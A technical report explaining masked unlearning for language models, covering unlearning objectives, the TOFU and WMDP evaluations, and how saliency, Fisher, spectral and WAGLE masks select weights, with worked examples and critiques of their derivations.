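# Saliency and attribution masks for language model unlearning

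## What is masked unlearning, and how is it judged?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular training examples from a trained model. For a large language model, these might be a private person's details, the text of a copyrighted novel, or material that would help someone build a weapon. Retraining the model without those examples would remove their influence completely, but it takes far too much compute for a large model. Most practical methods therefore train the existing model a little further, with an objective meant to remove the unwanted knowledge. Masked unlearning restricts this extra training to only some of the model's parameters.

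A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Given some text, it returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and computes a loss, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to that token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The gradient is the list of the loss's derivatives, one per weight. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly and the others stayed fixed. Training repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction opposite to its derivative, and the learning rate sets the size of the step.

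### The unlearning objectives

Unlearning needs two collections of text. The forget set holds the examples whose influence should go, and the retain set holds examples on which the model should behave as before. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, write the task as a single minimisation:

minimise ℓ_f(θ) + λ ℓ_r(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, ℓ_f is the forget loss, ℓ_r is the retain loss, and λ (zero or more) sets how much the retain loss counts. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss on the retain set. Most innovation has been in the forget loss.

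Gradient ascent increases the ordinary loss on the forget set instead of reducing it. The loss has no upper bound, so the process has no natural stopping point. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the model's general performance soon dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) traces the instability to weights and gradients that can grow uncontrollably in the feed-forward blocks, the layers between a model's attention layers.

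Gradient difference adds the retain loss, so that training climbs on the forget set and descends on the retain set at the same time.

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats each forget example as a rejected answer and lowers its probability relative to the original model's. This effect weakens as the probability falls, so the loss has a lower bound. The parameter β controls the weakening, and NPO reduces to gradient ascent as β approaches zero.

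Preference optimization trains the model to answer the forget questions with some version of "I don't know". RMU pushes the hidden states (the model's intermediate vectors) that forget text produces towards a fixed random direction.

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) also uses two related methods in its experiments. WGA is gradient ascent with more weight on tokens that the model gives high probability. DPO trains on pairs of answers, with "I don't know" as the preferred answer and the original answer as the rejected one.

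### The mask

A parameter mask m is a list of zeros and ones. Jia and colleagues put it into the objective by replacing θ everywhere with

m ⊙ θ + (1 − m) ⊙ θ₀

where θ₀ is the original model and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Where the mask has a one, the model uses the new, trainable value. Where it has a zero, the model keeps the old one. Take a model with just two weights, 0.5 and −0.2, and the mask (1, 0). Whatever training does, the second weight stays at −0.2. A mask of all ones gives back the full-parameter update.

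To build a mask, one scores every weight, sets a threshold so that the top-scoring share get ones and the rest get zeros, and then trains with any of the objectives above. Methods differ in how they score the weights. SalUn uses the size of the forget loss's gradient, while WAGLE also accounts for the effect on the retain loss. The natural control is a random mask, which lets training change the same number of units, chosen by chance.

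A mask can select single weights, neurons or whole modules. When it selects neurons, all the weights attached to one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer are updated or frozen together. In several studies, these are the unit's output weights, called its value vector. MemFlex selects among LoRA modules, which are small add-on matrices that hold the change to a larger matrix. Lee and colleagues modified WAGLE and MemFlex to score value vectors so that they could compare them on equal terms, but concede that this may not reflect what each method's designers intended.

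Masks also differ in when they are computed. Jia and colleagues compute theirs once, before unlearning starts. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, this took about four minutes, compared with about thirty for the unlearning itself. The scores describe the original model, but the gradients change as soon as training begins, so a weight that ranked low at the start might rank high fifty steps later. Recomputing the mask during training would address this but take more compute. It would also let more weights change over the whole run than any single mask allows, which makes it somewhat harder to compare fairly with a fixed mask of the "same size".

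This report measures a mask's size by its density, the share of units that the mask allows to change. At 80% density, 20% of the units stay frozen. Many papers use the term sparsity instead, but inconsistently. In *WAGLE*, one figure's caption defines sparsity as the proportion of weights that unlearning updates, while the discussion of the same figure uses lower sparsity to mean that more weights are updated. *WAGLE* recommends selecting between 80% and 95% of the weights, and a reader who mistook that for the frozen share would think unlearning changes at most 20% of the weights, when it may change up to 95%.

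A density figure should also include what it is a percentage of. Lee and colleagues usually make 10% of the value vectors trainable. This is far less than 10% of the model, because value vectors make up only one of several weight matrices in each layer.

### Why a frozen weight can still move

Setting a weight's gradient to zero before each step freezes the weight under plain gradient descent with no weight decay, but does not fully freeze it under AdamW, the optimizer that Jia and colleagues use by default.

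The reason is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, designed AdamW to apply this pull directly to the weights rather than through the gradient. If the decay were a penalty in the loss, zeroing the gradient would remove it too. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) writes out the PyTorch version, in which every step multiplies each weight by 1 − ηζ regardless of the gradient, where η is the learning rate and ζ the decay coefficient. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives 0.01 as a common value for the coefficient. With a learning rate of 0.00001, each step still shrinks a "frozen" weight by one part in ten million.

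This shrinkage stays tiny over a whole run. Five passes over 400 examples in batches of 32 take about 63 steps, which shrink the weights by about six parts in a million in total. With batches of 16 and a higher learning rate of 0.00008, which Lee and colleagues use for NPO in one experiment, the total is about one part in ten thousand. Neither amount is likely to change what a model outputs, but the shrinkage matters to anyone who checks afterwards which weights changed, because under this shortcut nearly all of them would have.

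The formula with θ₀ does not have this problem, since the model uses the original value wherever the mask is zero. Copying the original values back after every step also works, as does setting the decay to zero if the mask is fixed from the start. If the mask changes mid-run, a newly frozen weight keeps drifting for some steps after its gradient becomes zero, because AdamW moves each weight by a running average of past gradients.

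### What a mask is supposed to buy

Supporters of masking hope for two benefits. The first is selectivity, which means preserving more of the knowledge the model should keep for the same degree of forgetting. If the unwanted facts sit in a limited set of weights, changing only those weights should spare everything else.

The other is robustness, meaning that the forgetting survives later changes to the model, such as further training or quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits). The idea is that an update aimed at where the knowledge is stored would destroy it, while an update spread across the model might only hide it. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) describes the ideal as a model that stays competitive on most tasks and loses the target knowledge in a way that resists an adversary's attempts to extract it.

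A mask alone doesn't guarantee either benefit. It limits which parameters change, but changing a few parameters can alter a model's behaviour a great deal. Both benefits have to be tested empirically, which requires a way to measure forgetting.

### The tests

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark in which the right outcome is known. GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 invented authors, with twenty question-and-answer pairs for each. These people cannot have appeared in any model's original training data. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then tries to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Fine-tuning another copy on only the remaining authors takes little compute, and this retain model shows what perfect unlearning would produce.

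TOFU's forget quality metric measures forgetting by comparing the unlearned model with the retain model, which was never trained on the forget data. For each forget question, it computes a truth ratio, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded correct answer. If the question asks which genre an invented novelist writes in, a model trained on the novelist's profile gives "Historical Fiction" far more probability than "Romance", so the ratio is low, while a model that wasn't trained on it should give the two similar probabilities. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then measures the largest gap between the two models' cumulative distributions of ratios over the whole forget set, and forget quality is the p-value of that test. A value above the usual 0.05 threshold means that the test found no significant difference between the two models' truth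 ratios.

Maini and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this measure. A model that outputs random words may give right and wrong answers equally low probabilities, and so score well on forgetting. They therefore pair the measure with model utility, which is the harmonic mean of three scores on each of three sets of questions. The scores are the probability of the correct answer, the overlap between the generated answer and the correct one, and the truth ratio. The questions cover the retained authors, real authors and world facts. A single low score reduces the harmonic mean more than it reduces the ordinary average. With eight scores at 0.9 and one at 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.81 and the harmonic mean is 0.48.

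Both measures are still in use, for example in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), but "forget quality" does not always mean the same thing. Jia and colleagues test the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set against its ratios on the retain set, and report one minus the p-value, so a high score means the two sets look different. Their figures therefore cannot be compared with those of other TOFU studies.

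WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It tests knowledge that models picked up in their original training. No retain model exists here, so success means that accuracy falls towards the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam in many subjects, stays close to its original level. The model that Jia and colleagues used, Zephyr-7B-beta, began at about 64% on the biology questions, 44% on the cybersecurity ones and 58% on MMLU. The cybersecurity score could therefore fall only about 19 points before reaching chance, which makes it hard to tell a good method from a mediocre one.

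Extraction strength measures how little of an answer a model needs to be given before it completes the rest word for word. If the question alone is enough, the score is 1. If the model needs the first five tokens of a twenty-token answer, the score is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, chose extraction strength from five candidate measures. They scored many unlearned models before and after attacking them with jailbreak prompts, a little retraining, readings of their internal states, and noise in the target text. A good measure should rank the models in roughly the same order both times, and extraction strength did this best under retraining and internal readings.

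*Learning What to Forget* (2026) notes that, under this metric, one wrong token late in an answer can hide near-perfect recall. A model that gets the first nineteen of twenty tokens right and misses the last scores zero, the same as a model that gets nothing right.

### Comparing methods that stop at different points

Each of these tests gives one score for forgetting and one for retention, and both depend on when training stopped. If one method removes 90% of the target knowledge and keeps 40% of the rest, while another removes 60% and keeps 80%, neither is better on both counts. The first method might have beaten the second on both if it had been stopped earlier, but we can't tell from these scores alone.

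*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports every method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked. But Maini and colleagues had found that with gradient difference and preference optimization, utility fell sharply as forget quality rose, then recovered as forget quality declined. A method that behaves this way may well be reported at the epoch where its utility is lowest.

Wang and colleagues show that the choice of when to stop unlearning can make forgetting scores very misleading. When they removed 5% of the TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B, gradient ascent drove extraction strength to nearly zero on both the forget set and the retain set. They then blended each unlearned model with the original until most of the retention came back. Extraction strength on the forget set, which was 0.77 before unlearning, was 0.70 after blending for gradient ascent and 0.11 for NPO. Retention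 was only approximately matched, at 0.78 and 0.72. Almost all of the forgetting by gradient ascent had therefore been general damage. The ranking was reversed on the same model when only 1% of the authors had to be forgotten, with gradient ascent ahead of NPO.

The blend is a weighted average of the weights:

(1 − α) θ₀ + α θ

The blended model is the original model at α = 0 and the unlearned model at α = 1. If unlearning changed a weight from 0.50 to 0.46, its value at α = 0.25 is 0.49. A weight frozen by the mask has the same value in both models, so it stays unchanged in every blend.

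Lee and colleagues use this to replace the single pair with a curve. They unlearn each model until forgetting is nearly complete, tuning only the learning rate, and then raise α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which gives 21 models. For each one, they record forget strength (one minus extraction strength on the forget set) and retain strength (extraction strength on the retain set). AUES is the area under the curve. A method has a high AUES if retain strength stays high as forget strength rises, regardless of where its training stopped.

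MU95 comes from the same blends but uses TOFU's own measures. It is the forget quality at the point where model utility has fallen to 95% of its starting value. Lee and colleagues report it as a negative number, −20.37 for a Llama 3.1 model before unlearning, so it must be the logarithm of a p-value. Base ten fits best, because Maini and colleagues got a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ when they compared a Llama 2 model trained on all of TOFU's fictional authors with one trained on only 90% of them. The highest possible value is zero, as in the plots of *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024), and the 0.05 threshold is at about −1.3. A move from −20 to −10 is a large gain, but the unlearned model is still easy to tell from one that was never trained on the data.

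AUES and MU95 can rank methods differently because AUES covers every degree of forgetting, including stretches of the curve where the model is more damaged than any user would accept, while MU95 is measured where the damage is still mild. MU95 seems more relevant for choosing a method to deploy, though it depends on a single point and on a test that gibberish can pass. Both measures rely on models made by blending the two endpoints along a straight line, not on models from the path that training took. Wang and colleagues found that extraction strength changes smoothly and mostly in one direction along that line, which is the main reason to trust the curves.

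## How do gradients on the forget data select weights?

The simplest scoring methods need only the forget set and the original model. The best known of these is SalUn, short for saliency unlearning.

### SalUn

SalUn began as a method for image models. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, adapted the idea of a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel of an image affects a classifier's output. They replaced pixels with weights. Their mask is

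m_i = 1 if |g_i| ≥ γ, and 0 otherwise

where g_i is the derivative of the forget loss with respect to weight i, averaged over the forget set and taken at the original weights θ₀, and γ is a threshold. For image classifiers, the loss in this formula is the ordinary classification loss on the forget images with their true labels. Gradient ascent minimises the negative of that loss, but the absolute value removes the sign, so the scores come out the same.

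Fan and colleagues set γ to the median of the gradient, which gives a density of 50%. They must mean the median of the absolute values, because a typical gradient has both positive and negative entries, so its signed median would be close to zero and nearly every weight would pass. A single threshold applies to the whole network, so a layer with large derivatives can fill much of the mask while another layer has very few weights in it.

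The training that follows uses a different loss. Each forget image gets a random wrong label, so a photograph of an aeroplane might now carry the label "frog", and the model minimises

loss(forget images, wrong labels) + α · loss(retain images, true labels)

with α setting how much the retain images count. At every step, the method multiplies the gradient of this sum by the mask. The retain images therefore affect how the selected weights move, but they have no influence on which weights the method selects.

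The mask is computed with true labels but the training uses wrong ones, so the mask might miss weights that are useful for that training. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) found that this mismatch was moderate. Its main experiment found that SalUn's mask did no better than a random one at erasing an image class from a classifier's internal features. To measure the mismatch, it compared masks computed from the same forget images with true labels and with random labels. Their Jaccard overlap (the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in either) was 0.67 on one image dataset and 0.73 on another. At 50% density, the two masks therefore shared about 81% and 84% of their weights, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

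In Fan and colleagues' experiments, masking helped random labelling a lot but barely helped gradient ascent. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and removed a random 10% of the training images. They then compared each unlearned model with one retrained from scratch, using accuracy on the forgotten, retained and test images and a test of whether an attacker can tell which images the model trained on. Random labelling with a full-parameter update differed from the retrained model by 7.15 percentage points on average, and the mask cut this to 1.15. Nearly all of the improvement was on the attacker test. With gradient ascent, the same kind of mask reduced the average gap only from 4.12 to 4.06, so the mask seems to have fixed a problem specific to random labelling. Fan and colleagues also searched over mask densities for SalUn, a setting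 the unmasked method didn't have.

The mask itself is cheap. Random labelling took 2.64 minutes without it and 2.66 with it.

Fan and colleagues don't present 50% as a universal choice. (They report the frozen share, which they call "sparsity", so the densities here are 100% minus theirs.) When they tried to remove the aeroplane class from an image generator, a density of 90% removed it but made the other pictures worse, while a density of 10% failed to remove it. The best density for the classifier fell as the forget set grew, even though there was more to forget. A larger forget set also pushes the model harder, and they argue that this calls for updating fewer weights.

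They also tried a version with no threshold, which penalises the sum of the absolute changes in all the weights, so that training determines which weights change. Its average gap was worse, at 2.19 against 1.15 with the threshold. They left language models for later work, so the 50% default was adopted for language models without any evidence that it suited them.

### Multiplying by the weight

A derivative shows how fast the loss changes, regardless of how large the weight is. Weight-times-gradient scoring instead estimates what would happen to the loss if one deleted the weight. Deleting weight i means changing it by −θ_i, so to first order

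ℓ_f(with weight i at zero) − ℓ_f(θ₀) ≈ −θ_i g_i

and the score is the absolute value of θ_i g_i. The estimate assumes that the derivative stays the same all the way to zero, which is safer for a weight of 0.01 than for one of 1.00. SNIP, a pruning method from 2018, uses this score to decide which connections of an untrained network to keep. In unlearning, the high scorers are the weights that training may change.

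Suppose a model has five weights, and the mask may select two of them, a density of 40%.

| Weight | Value | Forget gradient | Saliency | Size of weight × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.40 | **0.40** | 0.004 |
| 3 | −0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.080** |
| 4 | 0.20 | −0.30 | **0.30** | **0.060** |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.010 |

Saliency selects weights 2 and 4, so its mask is (0, 1, 0, 1, 0). Weight times gradient selects weights 3 and 4, so its mask is (0, 0, 1, 1, 0). Only saliency selects weight 2, because the loss is very sensitive to that weight, but the weight is so close to zero that deleting it would barely change the loss.

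Unlearning doesn't usually delete weights, though. Gradient descent steps against the derivative, so it would make weight 3 more negative than −0.80 and weight 4 larger than 0.20, moving both away from zero. Weight-times-gradient scoring has therefore picked these two weights for the effect of setting them to zero, when training would move them in the opposite direction.

A better argument for multiplying by the weight is that raw derivatives depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Each hidden unit in a Llama model's feed-forward layer has a set of input weights to which its activation is proportional. Doubling those weights and halving the unit's output weights leaves the model's function unchanged. But it also doubles the derivative for each output weight and halves the derivative for each of those input weights, so a saliency mask might include different weights even though the model behaves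 the same. The product of weight and derivative is the same in both versions. A high saliency score therefore partly reflects how the model happens to divide its scale between layers. This doesn't make saliency wrong, since gradient descent would also train the two versions differently.

### Squaring before averaging

The diagonal Fisher score uses the same derivatives but squares them before averaging over the N forget examples:

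F_i = (1/N) Σ_n g_i(n)²

g_i(n) is the derivative for weight i on example n alone. Strictly, this is the "empirical" Fisher score, because it uses the answers in the data rather than answers sampled from the model. With one forget example, the score is the square of the saliency score, so it ranks the weights in the same order and would select weights 2 and 4 in the table.

With several forget examples, the two scores can rank weights differently, because SalUn averages the derivatives before taking the absolute value, so opposite signs cancel. Suppose one weight has derivatives of 0.3 and −0.3 on two forget examples, and another has 0.1 on both. Their saliency scores are 0 and 0.1, while their Fisher scores are 0.09 and 0.01. Changing the first weight slightly would help the model forget one example but strengthen its memory of the other, which is a reason to leave it out of the mask. A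 mask based on Fisher scores would favor that weight because each example's loss is sensitive to it.

In image classifiers, the distinction hardly matters. Habbati and colleagues found Jaccard overlaps of 0.83 and 0.94 between Fisher and SalUn masks at 50% density, so the two masks shared about 91% and 97% of their weights. However, each forget set was a single image class, whose examples probably push many weights in similar directions. With a forget set of unrelated facts in a language model, the gradients might cancel more and the masks might overlap less.

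### What a high score establishes

A high saliency score means that, at the original weights, a small change to the weight has a large effect on the forget loss. In the first step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, weight i moves by −ηg_i, which lowers the forget loss by about ηg_i². In the five-weight example, saliency selects weights 2 and 4, which provide 96% of the reduction from updating all five weights. No other pair provides more, and weights 3 and 4 provide only 38%.

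The same holds under AdamW, whose first step moves every weight by roughly the same distance whatever the size of its derivative (ignoring weight decay). The contributions are then proportional to |g_i|, and the two pairs provide 84% and 48%. So for a fixed number of weights, selecting by saliency lowers the forget loss the most in one small step. This justifies SalUn's rule, but only for that step and for the loss that produced the scores.

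A high-scoring weight doesn't necessarily store the forget data. For example, weight 2 has the highest saliency of the five but contributes almost nothing to the model's current output.

The score also doesn't measure how much a weight matters to retained knowledge. Two weights might both have a forget gradient of 0.3, while one has a retain gradient of zero and the other a retain gradient of 0.5. Saliency ranks them equally, although changing the second could do much more damage. SalUn relies on the retain loss during training to limit this damage, whereas other methods include retain data in the score.

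Another problem is that the scores give most weight to the text the model predicts least well. For the usual next-token loss, the size of a token's gradient is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Other things being equal, a token at p = 0.5 contributes fifty times as much as one at p = 0.99. If a model has memorised most of the forget set, the average gradient comes mostly from the rest, which least needs forgetting.

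A mask can go stale because the gradients change during unlearning. As gradient ascent lowers a memorised token's probability from 0.99 to 0.5, the token's contribution to the gradient grows about fiftyfold. Text that barely affected the mask's scores can then dominate the training, and the weights that would affect that text most may be frozen.

### Why NPO and gradient ascent give the same initial mask

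Researchers often combine a saliency mask with NPO instead of gradient ascent, and one might expect the mask to change with the loss. At the original model, it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues write the two losses, both to be minimised, as

L_GA = mean of log π_θ(y|x)

L_NPO = (2/β) · mean of log(1 + (π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^β)

where π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives to the whole answer y after the question x, π_ref is the original model, which stays fixed, and the mean runs over the forget set. Differentiating the NPO loss with the chain rule gives

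∇L_NPO = mean of w · ∇log π_θ(y|x), with w = 2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_ref^β)

The gradient of L_GA is the same expression without w. Before training starts, the current model is the original model, so π_θ equals π_ref and w = 2/(1 + 1) = 1 for every example. This makes the two gradients identical for any positive β. Zhang and colleagues also prove a match away from the starting point, but it requires β to approach zero. Since each example's gradient matches too, both losses give the same saliency, weight-times-gradient and Fisher masks.

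The result depends on log π_θ(y|x) being the sum of the log probabilities of the answer's tokens. Gradient ascent code often averages over tokens instead, which reduces the influence of each token in a long answer. If the NPO code sums and the gradient ascent code averages, the two masks can differ. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, can also make them differ if it is on while the scores are computed, because the two copies of the model would then not give exactly the same probabilities.

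The NPO and gradient ascent gradients differ once training begins. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) reports that w varied a lot between examples in the first epoch on TOFU but was mostly close to 1, so NPO at first behaved much like gradient ascent. As *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) also points out, w then shrinks as the model's confidence in the forget text drops. If each token in a twenty-token answer now has half its original probability, the ratio π_θ/π_ref is 2⁻²⁰. Raising this to the power β = 0.1 gives 2⁻², or 0.25, so w = 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. An answer whose probability hasn't changed still has w = 1. If the mask were recomputed at this point, answers the model had not yet forgotten would count more in the NPO scores.

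Gradient ascent and NPO have the same gradient at the original model, so a mask fixed at the start selects the same weights for both. Comparing "saliency with gradient ascent" to "saliency with NPO" therefore tests only the training losses, not which loss selects better weights. This doesn't apply to losses such as RMU or preference optimization, which have different gradients at the original model.

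### Filtering directions instead of weights

All the scores so far treat each weight separately. But most of a language model's weights are in matrices, and the gradient for a matrix is a matrix of the same shape. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (Bai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) filters patterns in this gradient matrix instead of single entries.

They use the singular value decomposition, which writes a gradient matrix G as a sum:

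G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, which gives a full matrix with a simple pattern. The singular value σ measures the pattern's strength. Spectral Saliency keeps a fixed share of the terms, starting with the strongest, and uses their sum as the gradient for that step. It repeats the calculation at each step.

A two-by-two matrix shows how this differs from a mask. Let the gradient be [3, 1; 1, 3], with the semicolon separating the rows. Its decomposition is

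[3, 1; 1, 3] = [2, 2; 2, 2] + [1, −1; −1, 1]

with singular values of 4 and 2. A coordinate mask at 50% density keeps the two largest entries and gives [3, 0; 0, 3], which freezes two weights. Keeping the stronger of the two patterns gives [2, 2; 2, 2], which moves all four weights, and moves two of them further than the original gradient would have. So a keep ratio of 50% in Spectral Saliency is not a density of 50%. The filter restricts the directions in which a matrix can move at each step and may leave no weight frozen.

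Bai and colleagues also filter a different gradient from SalUn's. They use the sum of the forget and retain gradients, so retained data affects the selection, but only through that sum. They argue for dropping weak patterns because a weak sum can result from two strong gradients that cancel. They prove that if the singular value is at most half the combined size of the forget and retain signals in some direction, the cosine between those signals is −0.5 or lower, meaning they point in largely opposite directions. A step in a direction of strong conflict tends to improve one loss at the expense of the other.

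Bai and colleagues extend this argument to single weights and present it as an explanation of why SalUn works. If a weight has a forget gradient of 0.50 and a retain gradient of −0.45, the sum is only 0.05, and any small change that lowers one loss raises the other, so it makes sense not to select that weight. But SalUn uses only the forget gradient, so it scores the weight 0.50 and probably selects it. The argument supports a mask based on the combined gradient, not the one Fan and colleagues proposed.

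In their language-model experiments, Bai and colleagues apply the spectral filter only to the query, key and value matrices of the attention layers, which determine how the model relates the tokens in a text to each other, and keep 20% of the singular values. The rest of the model, including the feed-forward layers, gets precomputed coordinate masks with a ratio of 0.10, which presumably means that 10% of the weights can change. In the Llama-2-7B model they tested, the query, key and value matrices hold only about a quarter of the weights in each layer, so most of the model still uses coordinate masks.

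Bai and colleagues describe their algorithm with plain gradient steps but train the language models with AdamW, which rescales each weight's update separately. This rescaling generally brings back some of the directions that the filter removed.

Bai and colleagues tested two existing unlearning objectives on TOFU, with and without Spectral Saliency. ME+GD combines an entropy-based forget loss with a retain loss. IDK+AP teaches the model to answer "I don't know" to the forget questions while preserving its other answers. The score averages a utility measure and a forgetting measure, each between 0 and 1, and higher is better.

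| Objective | Authors to forget | Without Spectral Saliency | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ME+GD | 1% | 0.8201 | 0.8538 |
| ME+GD | 5% | 0.8391 | 0.8342 |
| ME+GD | 10% | 0.8409 | 0.8519 |
| IDK+AP | 1% | 0.7602 | 0.7856 |
| IDK+AP | 5% | 0.7501 | 0.7562 |
| IDK+AP | 10% | 0.7438 | 0.7475 |

Five of the six scores rise. The average gain is 0.0125, but almost four fifths of it comes from the two tests with 1% of the authors, which is two people and forty questions. The average gain in the other four tests is 0.004. Bai and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs for these results, so it is hard to tell whether gains that small are more than noise.

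None of these language model tests includes SalUn or any other mask made up only of coordinates, so the gains over unmasked training could come from the spectral filter or from the coordinate masks on the other three quarters of each layer. An experiment with coordinate masks throughout would separate the two. On image models, Spectral Saliency did beat SalUn. The average gap to a retrained model fell from 1.21 to 1.10 when the classifier had to forget 10% of CIFAR-10, and from 7.40 to 5.35 on a harder dataset with 200 classes.

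## How do masks take into account the knowledge to be kept?

Saliency scores don't account for retained knowledge, so several methods also compute the gradient of the retain loss with respect to each weight and combine it with the forget gradient. When a weight has a large retain gradient, some methods freeze it and others train it if the change would help both losses. WAGLE can rank such a weight near the top whether or not the change would help both.

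Importance to general performance is a poor guide by itself to which weights unlearning should change. Jia and colleagues tested it with Wanda, a pruning method that ranks weights by their size and typical input. When they let NPO train only the weights that Wanda would keep, forgetting on TOFU fell sharply as fewer weights could change. They designed WAGLE to score each weight's importance to both the knowledge to be forgotten and the knowledge to be kept.

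### How WAGLE derives its score

WAGLE is based on a thought experiment in which we rescale one weight slightly, retrain the model to do as well as possible on the retain set, and measure how much the forget loss changes. A weight with a large effect is a good candidate for unlearning.

To formalise this, Jia and colleagues give each weight a multiplier. The list of multipliers is ε, and the model uses ε ⊙ θ in place of θ. A multiplier of 1 + μ changes weight i from θ_i to (1 + μ)θ_i, so μ = −1 deletes it. The problem then has two levels:

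find ℓ_f(ε ⊙ θ*(ε)) − ℓ_f(θ₀)

where θ*(ε) is the θ that minimises ℓ_r(ε ⊙ θ)

The lower level is the retraining, and the upper level is the resulting change in the forget loss. The setup assumes that the original model already minimises the retain loss, so θ*(ε) equals θ₀ when every multiplier is 1.

Nobody can retrain a large model once per weight, so the method estimates the answer for small μ. By a first-order Taylor expansion, the change in the forget loss is roughly μ times its derivative with respect to the multiplier. The chain rule writes this derivative as the forget gradient g_i times the rate at which the effective weight ε_iθ_i* changes. For a single weight, at ε = 1, the product rule gives that rate as

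θ_i + dθ_i*/dε_i

The θ_i comes from the rescaling itself. The second part, called the implicit gradient, is how fast retraining moves the weight in response.

One can find the implicit gradient without retraining. At a minimum the gradient of the retain loss is zero, and it has to stay zero as the multipliers change. Differentiating that condition gives

dθ*/dε = −C H⁻¹

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the retain gradient at each weight changes when any weight moves. C describes how the same gradient changes when the multipliers move.

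For 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Jia and colleagues replace it with γI, which is γ times the identity matrix. This assumes that the retain loss has the same curvature γ in every weight, and that moving one weight never changes the gradient at another. They also approximate C by a diagonal matrix of retain gradients. If r_i is the retain gradient for weight i, the implicit gradient is then −r_i/γ. (Their appendix gives the Hessian as (1/γ)I, but the final formula follows the version in the main text.)

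Substituting this, and dropping both the common factor μ and a smaller term in μ², gives the score:

S_i = θ_i g_i − (1/γ) r_i g_i

WAGLE gives each weight a score S_i with two terms. The first is the weight-times-gradient score, and the second brings in the retain set. WAGLE selects the weights with the largest absolute values of S_i.

The formula can be written as g_i(θ_i − r_i/γ). If the retain loss had curvature γ, one step of Newton's method, a standard way to find a minimum, would move the weight from θ_i to θ_i − r_i/γ. WAGLE therefore multiplies the forget gradient g_i by an estimate of the weight's value after retraining, while the simpler score multiplies it by the current value.

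The derivation has a serious gap, because retraining can undo the rescaling. Suppose the retain loss is lowest when a weight is 0.50. With a multiplier of 1.1, retraining shrinks the weight to about 0.455, so the product is 0.50 again and the forget loss is unchanged. The same holds for every weight and every nonzero multiplier, so the exact answer to the two-level problem is zero for any small μ.

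WAGLE's formula gives a different result because its approximation of C omits θ_i times the curvature. If that term is restored and the Hessian is still set to γI, the θ_i g_i part cancels, leaving only −(1/γ) r_i g_i. This remainder should also be zero, since the setup assumes that the retain gradient is zero at the original model. Deleting a weight would be different, because retraining cannot restore a weight that is multiplied by zero, but an expansion for small μ approximates deletion poorly.

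It seems better to treat WAGLE as a heuristic that adds two plausible scores. The case for it then rests on experiments on TOFU and WMDP, where it gave better average forgetting and utility than full-parameter updates.

### What γ does

The two terms of the score are equal in size when γ = |r_i|/|θ_i|. If the retain gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model has length 1, a typical entry is about 0.00001. The table uses this value for r_i and compares r_i/γ with a weight of 0.01.

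| γ | Where WAGLE uses it | r_i/γ | The score is close to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | TOFU, WMDP | 10 | −(1/γ) r_i g_i |
| 10⁻³ | Not used | 0.01 | Neither term alone |
| 10⁴ | Harry Potter | 10⁻⁹ | θ_i g_i |
| 10⁶ | Detoxification | 10⁻¹¹ | θ_i g_i |

The retain data have almost no influence on the mask for the Harry Potter task (forgetting the text of the novels) or for detoxification (making a model's answers less toxic). At γ = 10⁴, the retain gradient for this weight would have to be 100 for the second term to equal the first. The mask is effectively a weight-times-gradient mask, and the retain set matters only during training.

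For TOFU and WMDP, the score is almost entirely the product of the forget and retain gradients. A weight with a retain gradient near zero scores low even if its forget gradient is large, although it may well be the safest weight to change. At its recommended densities of 80% to 95%, WAGLE mainly freezes weights with a small gradient on either set on these benchmarks. The weights that matter most to both sets stay trainable, which is odd for a method meant to protect retained knowledge.

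Jia and colleagues justify these choices by using the size of the retain gradient as a rough guide to the curvature. If the retain set resembles the training data, as in TOFU, the model sits near a minimum of the retain loss, so the gradient is small and they choose a small γ. If it doesn't, they consider the estimate unreliable and choose a larger γ. The Harry Potter task fits this rule, since its retain set is general web text and its γ is larger. But the WMDP retain set is also text unrelated to the hazardous topics, and they use the small γ there.

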